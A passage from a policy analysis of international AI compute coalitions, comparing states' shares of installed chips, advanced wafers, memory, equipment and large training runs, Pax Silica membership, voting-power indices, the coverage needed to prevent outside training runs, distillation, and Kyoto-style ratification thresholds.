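ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes broad export controls, modelled a complete decoupling from the Chinese market (ITIF 2025). It estimates that American chip firms would lose about $77 billion of sales in the first year, and that competitors in other countries would gain part of those sales. Lower sales would leave American firms with less to spend on research. If the estimate is right, a chip-producing state has a reason to stay outside the coalition and take the sales that members give up.

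The Institute for Progress (IFP) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about Nvidia's H200 chip in 2026. Suppliers of advanced logic, high-bandwidth memory and packaging could not meet demand that year, and some customers offered twice the regular price. IFP argues that the capacity used to make H200s for China would almost certainly have gone to chips for American customers. If so, a ban on H200 sales to China would cost Nvidia little, because it could sell its output to other customers.

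IFP's argument is convincing while the shortage lasts. ITIF's model covers the permanent loss of a market for all kinds of chips, most of which have no other buyers waiting. A government deciding whether to join a lasting coalition would also have to consider the years after the shortage, when losing Chinese customers might reduce Nvidia's sales.

Value shares also show which members could afford to compensate reluctant ones. The $9 billion of ASML sales that the MATCH Act would put at risk equals 7.5% of Nvidia's annual pre-tax income in the United States. That income belongs to Nvidia's shareholders, so the US government would have to fund any payment to the Netherlands through taxes or an export fee. But because gains along the chain are so unequal, a deal that leaves every member better off is easier to find than ASML's small share might suggest.

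### Cheap parts that can stop production

The case against using value to measure coverage is that value is a poor guide to who can stop production. An input's share of the cost is useful for estimating the effect of small changes. If packaging became 10% more expensive, a B200 would cost $110 more, which is 0.3% of its price. But if packaging stopped, no B200s could be made, and TSMC would block each $35,000 sale by giving up $1,100 of revenue.

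China has this kind of hold over American fabs. It supplies just over 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy, but has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make chips, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026). Powell reports in *Ever heard of Fluorspar?* that the Chinese government extended a suspension of its rare earth export controls in November 2026, but only until 10 January 2027.

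Powell, a critic of the American approach to AI, thinks certain gases matter more than most governments realise. Nearly every advanced process for making logic and memory chips uses nitrogen trifluoride to clean equipment and tungsten hexafluoride to deposit metal. China produces much of the world's supply, and its own growing chip industry needs more each year, so exports could fall even without an official ban.

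A supplier's hold over buyers lasts only until they find another source. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) considers self-sufficiency unrealistic for the American chip industry, but expects reserves, investment and second suppliers that fabs have tested in advance to greatly reduce China's leverage. Buyers can also come to depend on a product that is easy to replace today. USCC's *Chained to China* (2025), from a commission that advises the US Congress, warns that cheap Chinese chips made on older processes could drive other producers out of business. The United States might then need China's chips for a wide range of electronic devices, even though each chip is worth very little.

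Taiwan's importance also far exceeds its share of the value. In a separate commentary, ITIF (2025) cites a US International Trade Commission working paper in which a major disruption of Taiwanese supply raises US logic chip prices by 59%. Yet Taiwan makes only 18% of the world's semiconductors. The 59% may understate the problem for AI developers, because higher prices bring in more chips only if another fab can make them.

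In ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*, Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft argues that lithography is the strongest point of leverage over China's future AI computing power, because it is the hardest part of chipmaking to copy. Yet ASML, which makes lithography machines, gets only about 1% of a B200's price. ASML in turn depends on mirrors from the German company Zeiss, as the political scientist Henry Farrell describes in *The chokepoint view has a massive blind spot*, a post on his blog Programmable Mutter. Zeiss's share of the price must be smaller still.

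Value shares can also change without any change in control. SemiAnalysis put Nvidia's gross margin on the H100 at over 85%, when buyers had few alternatives and paid what Nvidia asked. If memory makers doubled their prices and Nvidia couldn't pass on the increase, memory's share of a B200's price would rise from 8% to 17%. South Korea would then seem twice as important, even though who makes the memory, and where, had not changed.

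High margins are some evidence of control, since a firm can earn them only if its customers have no better alternative. But Nvidia's customers could find a substitute sooner than buyers of ASML's EUV machines could. If Nvidia stopped selling, TSMC could use the same wafers to make chips designed by Google or AMD, though developers would have to adapt their software.

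## Which states count under each measure

To cover 75% of the frontier, a coalition needs the United States if the measure is installed chips, equipment sales, training runs or the price of an AI chip. It needs Taiwan if the measure is advanced wafers, and South Korea if it is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). No state is necessary on every measure. China is not necessary on any measure at 75%, but a coalition needs it to cover 90% of training runs.

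### The six measures side by side

The figures below are shares of a world total, except those in the last column, which are shares of the price of one Nvidia B200. A dash means no reliable figure exists.

| | Installed compute | Logic wafers, 5 nm and finer | Equipment sales | HBM revenue | Runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP | Price of a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Date** | 2022 to mid-2026 | Late 2025 | 2025 | Q2 2026 | Mid-2025 | Blackwell generation |
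| **Attribution rule** | Location | Location | Headquarters | Headquarters | Parent's headquarters | Headquarters |
| United States | 72% | 5% or more | 35–46% | 18% | 79% | 83% |
| China | 10% | About 0% | 9% | About 0% | 12% | – |
| Taiwan | – | 85% | – | 0% | 0% | 6% |
| South Korea | – | Up to 10% | – | 83% | 0% | 7% |
| Netherlands | – | – | 20%, and all EUV machines | 0% | 0% | Up to 1% |
| Japan | – | – | Up to 36% | 0% | 0% | – |
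| France | – | – | – | 0% | 6% | – |
| Saudi Arabia | – | – | – | 0% | 3% | – |

The columns follow different attribution rules because analysts can trace memory sales to firms but use customs records to trace chips to places. Averaging across the American row would therefore mix chips in the United States with machines that American firms build in Malaysia.

The installed-compute column has the most dashes because customs data don't reliably show how the 18% held by states other than the United States and China is divided among them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the whole European Union below 5% in 2025 and note that South Korea, Italy and Australia have no publicly known large AI cluster. Their figure for China is 14%, close to the figure from lists of known clusters and well above the customs estimate, so their European figure probably shouldn't go in this column.

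In the wafer column, TSMC's plants in Taiwan and Arizona account for 90%. Samsung, Intel and smaller producers make the rest in unknown proportions, so the true American share could be from 5% to 15%. China's share is zero only if SMIC's newest process is classed as 7 nm.

The B200 column adds up to 96% because the other 4% pays for failed packages and small components from several states. ASML's 1% comes out of what TSMC and the memory makers receive, so adding it to their shares would count the money twice.

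### The smallest groups that pass

Readers can use these figures to look for the smallest group of states that reaches a given threshold on each measure. EUV machines have their own row because shares of total equipment sales don't show who controls these machines.

| Measure | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed compute | United States | United States and China, or United States and other hosts with 3% | United States, China and other hosts with 8% |
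| Logic wafers, 5 nm and finer | Taiwan | Taiwan | Taiwan and United States |
| Equipment sales | United States and Netherlands | United States, Netherlands and Japan | The same three and probably China |
| EUV machines | Netherlands | Netherlands | Netherlands |
| HBM revenue | South Korea | South Korea | South Korea and United States |
| Runs of at least 10²⁵ FLOP | United States | United States | United States and China |
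| Price of a B200 | United States | United States | United States and South Korea, but only just |

The United States has 72% of installed compute, three points short of the 75% threshold. Adding China would bring the total to 82%. Without China, the coalition would need other hosts with at least three of the remaining 18 points, and one or two may be enough. If the United States keeps its recent share of new chips, it will pass 75% alone within a year. No coalition can reach 75% without the United States, because the rest of the world has only 28%.

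Taiwan passes the 75% threshold for advanced wafers on its own, and would still have about 81% if TSMC's share were at the bottom of Epoch AI's range. It would need a partner only if the coalition also counted older processes. In TrendForce's count for 2024, which includes everything at 16/14 nm and finer, Taiwan had 66%. Adding South Korea would bring that to 77%, or adding the United States would bring it to 76%. Adding China would bring it to exactly 75%, so whether that pair passes would depend on rounding.

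TrendForce forecasts that Taiwan will have about 55% of advanced chipmaking capacity in 2030 and the United States 28%. Together they would still meet the threshold, but all countries except the United States would have only 72%, which falls short. New fabs in Arizona could therefore make the United States necessary to any coalition that meets the threshold, which Taiwan meets alone today.

South Korea alone comfortably passes the threshold for HBM with 83%, and it would also have passed with the 79% it held in the previous four quarters. Passing the threshold for equipment takes three states, because the United States and the Netherlands together have only between 55% and 66%. The United States and Japan also fall short, since they reach at most 71% even with all the smaller suppliers outside China and the Netherlands.

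The United States accounts for 26 of the 33 training runs (79%), enough to pass on this measure alone. Without the eight American models that lack a numerical estimate, its share would fall to 72%, and it would need a partner here too.

Raising the threshold to 90% changes China's position most. All the other states together have 29 of the 33 runs (88%) and about 90% of installed compute, so on compute an error of one percentage point could change whether China is needed. A government that chose a 90% threshold because it sounds safer would give China a veto on the count of runs and perhaps on installed compute.

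To reach 75% on every measure, a coalition would need the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, and almost certainly Japan. If any one of the first four left, the coalition would fall below 75% on at least one measure, whichever other states joined.

### Real and possible groups

The same figures give rough scores for groups of any size. A range appears where the table above has gaps.

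| Group | Installed compute | Logic wafers | Equipment sales | EUV machines | HBM | Training runs | Price of a B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 72% | 5–15% | 35–46% | 0% | 18% | 79% | 83% |
| United States and China | 82% | 5–15% | 44–55% | 0% | 18% | 91% | At least 83% |
| Everyone except those two | 18% | 85–95% | 45–56% | 100% | 83% | 9% | Up to 17% |
| Supplier group: United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Netherlands | 72–90% | At least 90% | Up to 91% | 100% | About 100% | 79% | 96% |
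| Pax Silica, 25 signatory states | 72–90% | Up to 15% | Up to 71% | 0% | About 100% | 79% | At least 90% |
| Democratic compute coalition | 72–90% | At least 90% | Up to 91% | 100% | About 100% | 85% | At least 96% |
| Everyone except China | 90% | About 100% | 91% | 100% | About 100% | 88% | About 100% |

The United States and China together have the chips and the developers, so an agreement between them would cover nearly every organisation that has trained a very large model. But China adds almost nothing to the American position in advanced wafers, HBM or EUV machines, and the two governments could not stop other states from supplying these to one another.

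A group of all the other states has the opposite profile. It makes most of the wafers and memory and every EUV machine, but it hosts less than a fifth of the chips and has trained three of the 33 models. If the United States doesn't lead an AI coalition, Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect middle powers to try building their own, along the lines that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has advocated. By these figures, such a bloc would have strong leverage in any dispute over supplies but little frontier AI to regulate at home.

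The supplier group of five states scores almost as high as the whole world excluding China. It is weakest on training runs, where four of its members contribute nothing. Its score on compute is uncertain. South Korea has no known large cluster, and the Netherlands' share can't exceed the EU's small total, so the three points that the United States lacks would have to come mostly from Japan and Taiwan.

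### Pax Silica and the two missing signatures

Pax Silica is the closest existing match to such a supplier group, and its coverage depends heavily on which states have signed. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (Kertai, 2026) lists seven founding signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 there were 25 signatories.

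Kertai also counts 35 signatories of a separate AI Opportunity Statement, on expanding access to AI and encouraging its use. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes the statement's commitment as favouring growth over strict regulation. Counting the statement's signatories as Pax Silica members would overstate Pax Silica's membership by ten.

Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica but has not signed. It was a guest at the launch, according to the South China Morning Post. On 27 January 2026 it issued a joint statement with the United States about the Pax Silica Declaration. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* reports that American officials have hinted Taiwan may sign. Focus Taiwan's *台湾がパックス・シリカ会合に出席 「AI革命の重要な担い手」＝米国務省* (2026) confirms that Taiwan attended the summit in Washington on 25 June as a non-signatory.

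Taiwan participates in Pax Silica but has not accepted its declaration. Counting Taiwan raises the initiative's coverage of advanced wafers by 85 percentage points, from at most 15% to nearly all of them. Commentators sometimes include Taiwan's output. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity*, for example, lists TSMC's output among the strengths of the participating countries. That is fair when counting participants, but wrong when counting states that have accepted the declaration.

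The Netherlands is harder to classify because accounts of its status conflict. The South China Morning Post lists it among the participants that did not sign at the launch. The Elcano Royal Institute calls it a formal member, while CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls it only a guest. Combs (2026), in *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, lists it as a member at the June summit. The count of signatories suggests that it has not signed, because the seven founders, seven states that signed between January and May, ten in June and Italy in July already make 25 without it.

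The Netherlands belongs to the EU, and the European Commission announced in June that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration on the EU's behalf (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). If that signature counts for every member state, Pax Silica gains all EUV machines, up to 91% of equipment sales and France's two training runs. But the Dutch government decides whether ASML gets an export licence, so for a coalition that wants to withhold machines, the Commission's signature is a poor substitute for the Dutch government's.

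The latest step is the San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026, reproduced in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). In it, ten states call the protection of AI supply chains a shared endeavour and propose five working groups. The ten are the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, the Netherlands and the EU are not among them.

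These ten states score about the same as all 25 signatories. The other fifteen add nothing visible in the table, except perhaps a little installed compute. Pax Silica also deals with minerals, energy and finance, and none of the six measures counts mines or sovereign wealth funds, so this isn't necessarily a fault in the coalition. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that China does 69% of the world's rare-earth mining and almost 90% of the refining, and it attributes the inclusion of the UAE, Singapore and the United Kingdom largely to their capital.

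The Elcano Royal Institute also calls the original declaration a non-binding statement of intent. No signatory has promised to withhold anything, so Pax Silica's scores measure only what its signatories hold.

### The democratic compute coalition

*The Compute Coalition*, which Phillips-Robins and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment published in June 2026, proposes a group with a different purpose, in which democracies would work together to host and build more of the world's AI data centres. The group would be an informal network whose members would not need to agree on every question of AI policy.

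The proposal does not list the coalition's members, so any score requires guessing who they are. Its comparison of electricity supplies groups the United States with Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, and then adds India. Its account of the supply chain also relies on Taiwan. Together, these states pass 75% on every measure except possibly the proposal's main concern, installed compute.

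The case for the coalition starts with the difficulty of building data centres in the United States, where Phillips-Robins and colleagues point to slow grid connections, transformer shortages and growing local opposition. Allies could offer Canadian hydropower, Australian solar power or European capital. In return, they would get tax revenue and a say in how developers use the data centres on their soil.

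Speed matters more than any of this in their financial model of a 100-megawatt data centre, in which a year's delay costs an American project about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. They estimate the typical time from approval to operation at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. South Korea, which the coalition needs most for memory, is among the slowest of these places to install the finished chips.

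The UAE is the hard choice because it ranks first in the model but isn't a democracy. The researchers would work with the Gulf states without relying on them. They cite the UAE's ties to China and the Iranian strikes on two Amazon data centres there in March 2026. They also doubt that the region could host enough data centres, since the Gulf countries generated just over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, compared with 4,300 in the United States.

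Broad membership would protect the coalition's share if American construction slowed. In the model, a one-year delay drops the United States from second place to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Three of those four would be members, so much of the investment that left the United States could stay inside the coalition. The researchers warn that the model uses mainly public data and contestable assumptions, and that its exact ranking of countries is less reliable than the effect of delay.

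### How often a state tips the result

The Banzhaf index measures how often a state's decision to join matters, to which the state's share is a poor guide. To calculate it, one lists every group the states could form and picks out the winning ones, which reach the threshold. A state has a swing in each winning group that would fall below the threshold without it.

Banzhaf index = the state's swings ÷ the swings of all states

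Training runs suit the calculation because the holdings are whole numbers: 26 for the United States, four for China, two for France and one for Saudi Arabia. At a threshold of 85%, a group needs 29 of the 33 runs. Five groups have that many:

- the United States and China
- the United States, China and France
- the United States, China and Saudi Arabia
- the United States, France and Saudi Arabia
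- all four

The United States has a swing in all five groups. China is in four of them but has a swing in only three, because the group of four states would still have 29 runs without it. France and Saudi Arabia have one swing each, in the group that excludes China. There are ten swings, so the index is 50% for the United States, 30% for China, and 10% each for France and Saudi Arabia.

| | United States | China | France | Saudi Arabia |
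|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of runs | 79% | 12% | 6% | 3% |
| Index at a 75% threshold | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Index at 80% | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Index at 85% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Index at 90% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |

At 80%, Saudi Arabia has as much power with one model as China has with four, because the United States needs only one partner and any other state is enough. At 90%, China has as much power as the United States with less than a sixth of the runs, while France and Saudi Arabia have no power.

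Small errors in the count can change the index a lot. If one more French model were counted, a group would need 31 of 34 runs to reach 90%, and the United States and China together would have only 30. They would then need either France or Saudi Arabia. The index would be 37.5% each for the United States and China and 12.5% each for France and Saudi Arabia, so the extra French model would also raise Saudi Arabia's index.

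The index also treats every group as equally likely, which is unrealistic when some of these governments are rivals. And it measures only a state's power to move a coalition across a threshold. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare large hosts of AI data centres to the oil exporters in OPEC, and think that a state holding even a single-digit percentage of the world's supply could do real harm if it could credibly take that supply offline. A state with an index of zero may still have such leverage.

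### States whose standing depends on the counting rule

The United Kingdom's position changes most, from no runs above 10²⁵ FLOP if Google DeepMind's six models count as American to 18% of the total if they count as British. Counting them as British leaves the United States with 20 of 33 runs, or 61%, so it no longer passes 75% alone. To reach 90%, a coalition would then need the United States, the United Kingdom and China, and each would have a Banzhaf index of one third.

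A coalition of every state except China would hold well over 90% of installed compute if compute is counted by owner, about 90% if counted by location, and less than 90% if counted by user. China's share is just over 5% by owner and about 14% by user. The three estimates date from different months between late 2025 and mid-2026, but they differ too much for timing alone to explain.

Micron is American but stacks its HBM mainly in Taiwan, so its share counts toward the United States by headquarters and mainly toward Taiwan by location. As a result, the United States and South Korea together pass 90% of HBM by headquarters but not by location.

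Malaysia matters only when compute is counted by location. If the data centres in Johor hold 94% of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to large rented clusters, they have about 1.1 million. The world's stock was 15 to 20 million at the end of 2025. If it kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it reached 35 to 46 million by mid-November 2026, and Johor's share is 2% to 3%. That is close to the three percentage points the United States would need to reach the 75% threshold. If compute were counted by user, most of Johor's share would probably go to China.

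For a given coalition, though, the choice of rule matters only when it changes whether something counts toward that coalition. Google DeepMind's models may be counted as British or American, but Pax Silica includes both states and has 79% of the runs either way. OpenAI's planned site in Abu Dhabi will also count toward Pax Silica whether it is assigned to the UAE or the United States. A democratic coalition without the UAE would include the site only if sites were assigned by owner rather than location. The rule also affects whether Micron's memory counts toward Pax Silica, though the firm's new packaging plant in Singapore, a signatory, would bring some of the stacking inside the coalition.

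## How much coverage is enough

A coalition that holds 90% of the world's AI chips can still fail to prevent even one frontier training run by outsiders. The other 10%, about 4 million H100-equivalents, could repeat Grok 4's training run, the largest with a published estimate, about 25 times in three months. But a coalition with 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory would limit outsiders to a tenth of the new chips that need it, even if outsiders made most of the wafers. The coverage a coalition needs therefore depends on how much computing power it must keep outsiders from having, and by when.

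### What outsiders can make in a year

Because an AI chip needs logic dies, memory and packaging together, the number of chips outsiders can make is the lowest number that any one of these inputs allows:

outsiders' yearly output = minimum, over all inputs, of (outside supply of the input ÷ amount each chip needs)

Suppose each chip needs two logic dies, eight memory stacks and one package, and the world makes enough of all three for 10 million chips a year. Coalition A holds 70% of every input. Coalition B holds 20% of the dies, 30% of the packaging and 95% of the memory.

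| Input | Outside coalition A | Enough for | Outside coalition B | Enough for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 6 million | 3 million chips | 16 million | 8 million chips |
| Memory stacks | 24 million | 3 million chips | 4 million | 0.5 million chips |
| Packages | 3 million | 3 million chips | 7 million | 7 million chips |
| **Outsiders' output** | | **3 million chips** | | **0.5 million chips** |

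Outsiders could make six times as many chips facing coalition A as they could facing coalition B, even though A looks much stronger by average coverage (70%, compared with 48% for B).

B's position is more fragile, though. If producers outside B learned to make all the memory they needed, their output would rise from 0.5 million chips to 7 million, where packaging becomes the limit. The same breakthrough would not raise output outside A, because dies and packages would still limit it to 3 million. A coalition that relies on one scarce input therefore also needs to know the second-scarcest, since that determines how far outside output would rise if the first were no longer scarce.

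Designers can also change how much of an input each chip needs. With four memory stacks per chip instead of eight, those outside coalition B could make 1 million chips, though each would be worse at work that depends on memory. The extreme case is Huawei's 950PR, which has no high-bandwidth memory.

Stockpiles raise output too, but only once. If B's outsiders had saved 12 million stacks before the cut-off, they could make 2 million chips in the first year and 0.5 million a year after that.

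Outsiders' output can also rise while their share falls. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a scenario it considers very aggressive, in which Huawei makes 2 million AI chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. Huawei would add twice as many chips to China's stock in the second year, but its output, measured in computing power, would fall from 4% of Nvidia's to 2% because Nvidia is growing faster.

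### How soon a cut-off takes effect

Wafers, memory and packaging limit how many chips outsiders can make now. If a coalition withholds one of them, the effect reaches data centres within months, or later if outsiders have a stockpile. China's stockpile of foreign memory delayed the effect of the American ban by about two years.

Control over chipmaking equipment limits the factories that outsiders can open in future. The Netherlands and Japan could slow the building of advanced fabs for years by withholding lithography machines, but this wouldn't reduce the number of chips anyone has today. SMIC's difficulty in moving beyond 7 nm shows how long the limit can last.

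Installed chips stay usable whatever supplies a coalition cuts off. An export ban can stop more chips from reaching China, but it can't disable those that smugglers have already brought in.

Rented chips are the exception. Their owner can end the rental, so this is the quickest form of access to cut off. The US rule of November 2026 is a test of this. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, has told analysts to expect slower training of the company's Hunyuan models.

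The same article shows how owned chips would lessen the rule's effect. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance reportedly hold large stockpiles of advanced Nvidia chips. Many H200s are also said to be in Hong Kong, and Chinese authorities could let them into the mainland. Smaller developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have fewer chips of their own. Middlemen might also help developers rent chips in Japan or Kazakhstan instead. If so, the rule would move the rented computing power without reducing it much.

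These delays matter when a coalition chooses what to measure. A coalition worried about a training run next spring should look at installed chips and leases, because decisions about lithography machines can't affect that run. If it is worried about the 2030s, it should give more weight to equipment than to the chips installed today, which will be a small part of the total by then.

### What the chips left outside could train

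ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers rent about 1.2 million H100-equivalents in clusters large enough for frontier training. Assume that each does 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, that a run achieves 40% of the peak, and that it lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds:

1.2 × 10⁶ chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is more than seven times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates was used to train Grok 4. The rented chips are about 3% of the world's stock, so a coalition could cover 97% of installed compute and still leave this much outside it.

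The calculation assumes 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 is roughly twice as fast at 8-bit arithmetic, so a run entirely in 8-bit could reach 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on the same chips. A law that limits FLOP therefore has to specify how to count operations at different precisions. In their draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Scher and colleagues would count the 16-bit equivalent or the total number of operations, whichever is higher.

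A single run would also rarely get all the chips, because several companies share them, they are spread across different sites, and developers need them for experiments and for serving users. If four companies split the chips equally and each used half of its share for one run, each run would reach about 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, close to the compute used to train Grok 4. The rented chips could therefore let several Chinese developers match a large American run from 2025, but would probably not let any one of them do a run seven times as large.

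The number of chips at a single site also matters. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A state with many medium-sized sites may be able to serve a lot of users but struggle to train one very large model.

The calculation also works in reverse, to find the coverage that would prevent a run of a given size. At the same speed and utilisation, one H100-equivalent does about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days. The coalition must leave fewer chips outside than the run needs:

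minimum coverage = 1 − (chips needed for the run ÷ world stock)

The table uses a world stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, near the middle of the range for November 2026.

| Run to prevent | H100-equivalents needed for 90 days | Minimum coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold | 3,200 | 99.99% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 32,000 | 99.9% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of Grok 4 | 160,000 | 99.6% |
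| 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, if the largest runs kept growing fivefold a year | 960,000 | 97.6% |

These figures assume that outsiders pool all their chips for one run, which is too pessimistic if the outsiders are rivals. If no developer could gather more than a tenth of the outside chips, 96% coverage would be enough to prevent a run the size of Grok 4. But outsiders could get by with fewer chips by training for longer, because a 180-day run needs only half as many chips as a 90-day run with the same total compute.

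A coalition without China cannot reach even 96% coverage, because all other states together host only about 90% of the world's AI chips. The thresholds of 75% and 90% that seem natural are far too low for a coalition that aims to prevent every large run.

New chip production supports the same conclusion. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, about 1 to 2% of American output. If a B300 is worth about 2.5 H100s, that is 155,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. One year's production would be almost enough for one training run the size of Grok 4's at the low end, and enough for two at the high end.

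Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total, which is why they limit unmonitored clusters to only 16 H100-equivalents. At full speed, 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the largest run their agreement would allow, or five years at 40% utilisation.

### Falling compute needs

One objection to all such thresholds is that better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the requirement falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the 160,000 H100-equivalents needed to match Grok 4 in 90 days would fall to about 53,000 after one year and 18,000 after two. An outsider with 20,000 chips could then match Grok 4 in 90 days without buying or smuggling any more.

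Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, alone cut the computing needed about sevenfold, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. If a coalition sets its threshold by the average rate, a jump like this could suddenly make the threshold obsolete.

Methods also spread fast. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released the first reasoning model, several developers built their own within months, some with several times less training compute.

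The usual reply is that coalition members can also use the better methods, and on more chips. If everyone needs only a third as many chips as before, a developer with ten times as many as its rival still has ten times as many. Epoch AI doubts that followers gain enough from others' discoveries to close the gap.

This reply is convincing for a coalition that wants to stay ahead, but it does little for one that wants to keep a particular dangerous ability from outsiders, who eventually reach any fixed level. For example, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* predicts that a Chinese model will match Anthropic's Claude Mythos within months. Anthropic built Mythos, the first model to raise serious national security concerns, earlier in 2026.

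Scher and colleagues accept this and propose restricting research on better methods as well as chips. They admit that banning research is normally a bad idea but see no alternative, because if computing needs kept falling threefold a year, ordinary home computers would eventually be enough to build dangerous systems. Their proposal adds a second kind of coverage, the share of the world's capable researchers who live under the coalition's rules, which none of the six measures captures. They estimate that about 5,000 people work on frontier models at the top companies.

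Chips also matter after training. ChinaTalk points out that a developer needs plenty of computing power to offer a model to many users, even if it copied or stole the model. A coalition that can't keep outsiders from having a capable system may still be able to limit how many copies they run. That would help reduce risks that grow with the number of copies, such as automated research or large-scale hacking, but not risks that a single copy can cause.

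### Distillation and the 16-fold gap

Outsiders can also benefit from computing power they have no access to. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and so gains part of the benefit of the stronger model's training run without the chips it required. This is often legitimate, as when Black Forest Labs distilled its best image generator into smaller models of its own (CNAS 2026). CNAS (2026) uses the term "adversarial distillation" only for large-scale extraction through unauthorised access to American systems on behalf of a foreign adversary.

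The best evidence that distillation weakens coverage by chips comes from an IFP study. According to ServerNews, a Russian technology site, the study found that the United States has about 16 times China's computing power for training, yet the best Chinese models trail American ones by only about six and a half months. Epoch AI finds a similar average lag of seven months, with a range of 4 to 14. Heffernan adds that IFP would expect a 16-fold advantage to produce a lead of about 13 months without distillation, and that distillation closes roughly half of that gap.

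A critic could conclude that chips hardly matter if 16 times as many buy half a year. But even without distillation, one would expect the lead to be short. A developer with a sixteenth of the computing power is as far behind as the time in which the leaders' effective computing power grows sixteenfold:

lead in months = 12 × log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

With training compute growing fivefold a year and better methods adding a threefold gain, effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A 16-fold advantage is then a lead of about 12 months, close to IFP's figure of 13. If followers got none of the new methods, their effective compute would grow only fivefold a year, and the lead would be 21 months.

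Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years. The formula gives 10 months if growth is 15-fold a year and 17 months if it is fivefold, so the estimate fits best if followers are slow to pick up new methods.

A coalition gains little time by adding chips, because its lead grows with the logarithm of its compute advantage. Doubling the American advantage from 16-fold to 32-fold would raise the US share of the two countries' training compute from 94% to 97%, but at 15-fold annual growth it would lengthen the lead by only three months. Halving the advantage would shorten the lead by the same amount.

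The actual lead of six and a half months corresponds to a ratio of about four, so the 16-fold advantage has the effect of a fourfold one. Distillation may not explain all of the difference. In written testimony to a US House committee, Chan calls the Chinese distillation campaigns serious but says they can improve a model only to a limited extent and don't fully account for Chinese progress. China's government denies that Chinese developers distil American models maliciously.

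Part of the difference could also arise because the 16-fold ratio is between two countries, while the lag is between their best models. If American developers divide their chips among more competing projects, or use more of them to serve users, the ratio between the two countries' largest training runs is smaller than 16. A 16-fold national advantage would then have given a lead of less than 13 months even without distillation.

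Two limits reduce the threat that distillation poses to a coalition. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, which the coalition's developers control, although Chan notes that distillation campaigns use distributed networks of accounts to hide. It also mainly helps outsiders approach the coalition's best model and does little to help them overtake it. If coalition members agreed to stop training stronger models, outsiders would soon have nothing new to distil and would need their own chips to go further.

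The time a coalition gains therefore depends more on its closest competitor than on its share. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, while one that included China might last a couple of years before the next closest developer did. Adding China raises coverage of installed compute by only ten percentage points. Adding other states with the same ten points would hardly lengthen the pause, because China would still be about six months behind.

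Nobody has said how many months are enough either. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large that lead should be and getting no clear answer. Qian argues that this is because perceived threats influence the answer more than benchmarks do. If so, the lead might never feel wide enough, and a coalition that left its threshold undefined could keep raising it.

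### Thresholds in environmental treaties and export rules

Negotiators of environmental treaties have had to choose coverage thresholds before. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limits greenhouse gas emissions, could take effect only after 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55% of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had 36% of those emissions and Russia 17%, so the protocol could not take effect unless at least one of them ratified it.

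| Industrialised countries that ratify | Share of the group's 1990 emissions | Does the protocol take effect? |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | Yes |
| All but Russia | 83% | Yes |
| All but the United States | 64% | Yes |
| All but the United States and Russia | 47% | No |

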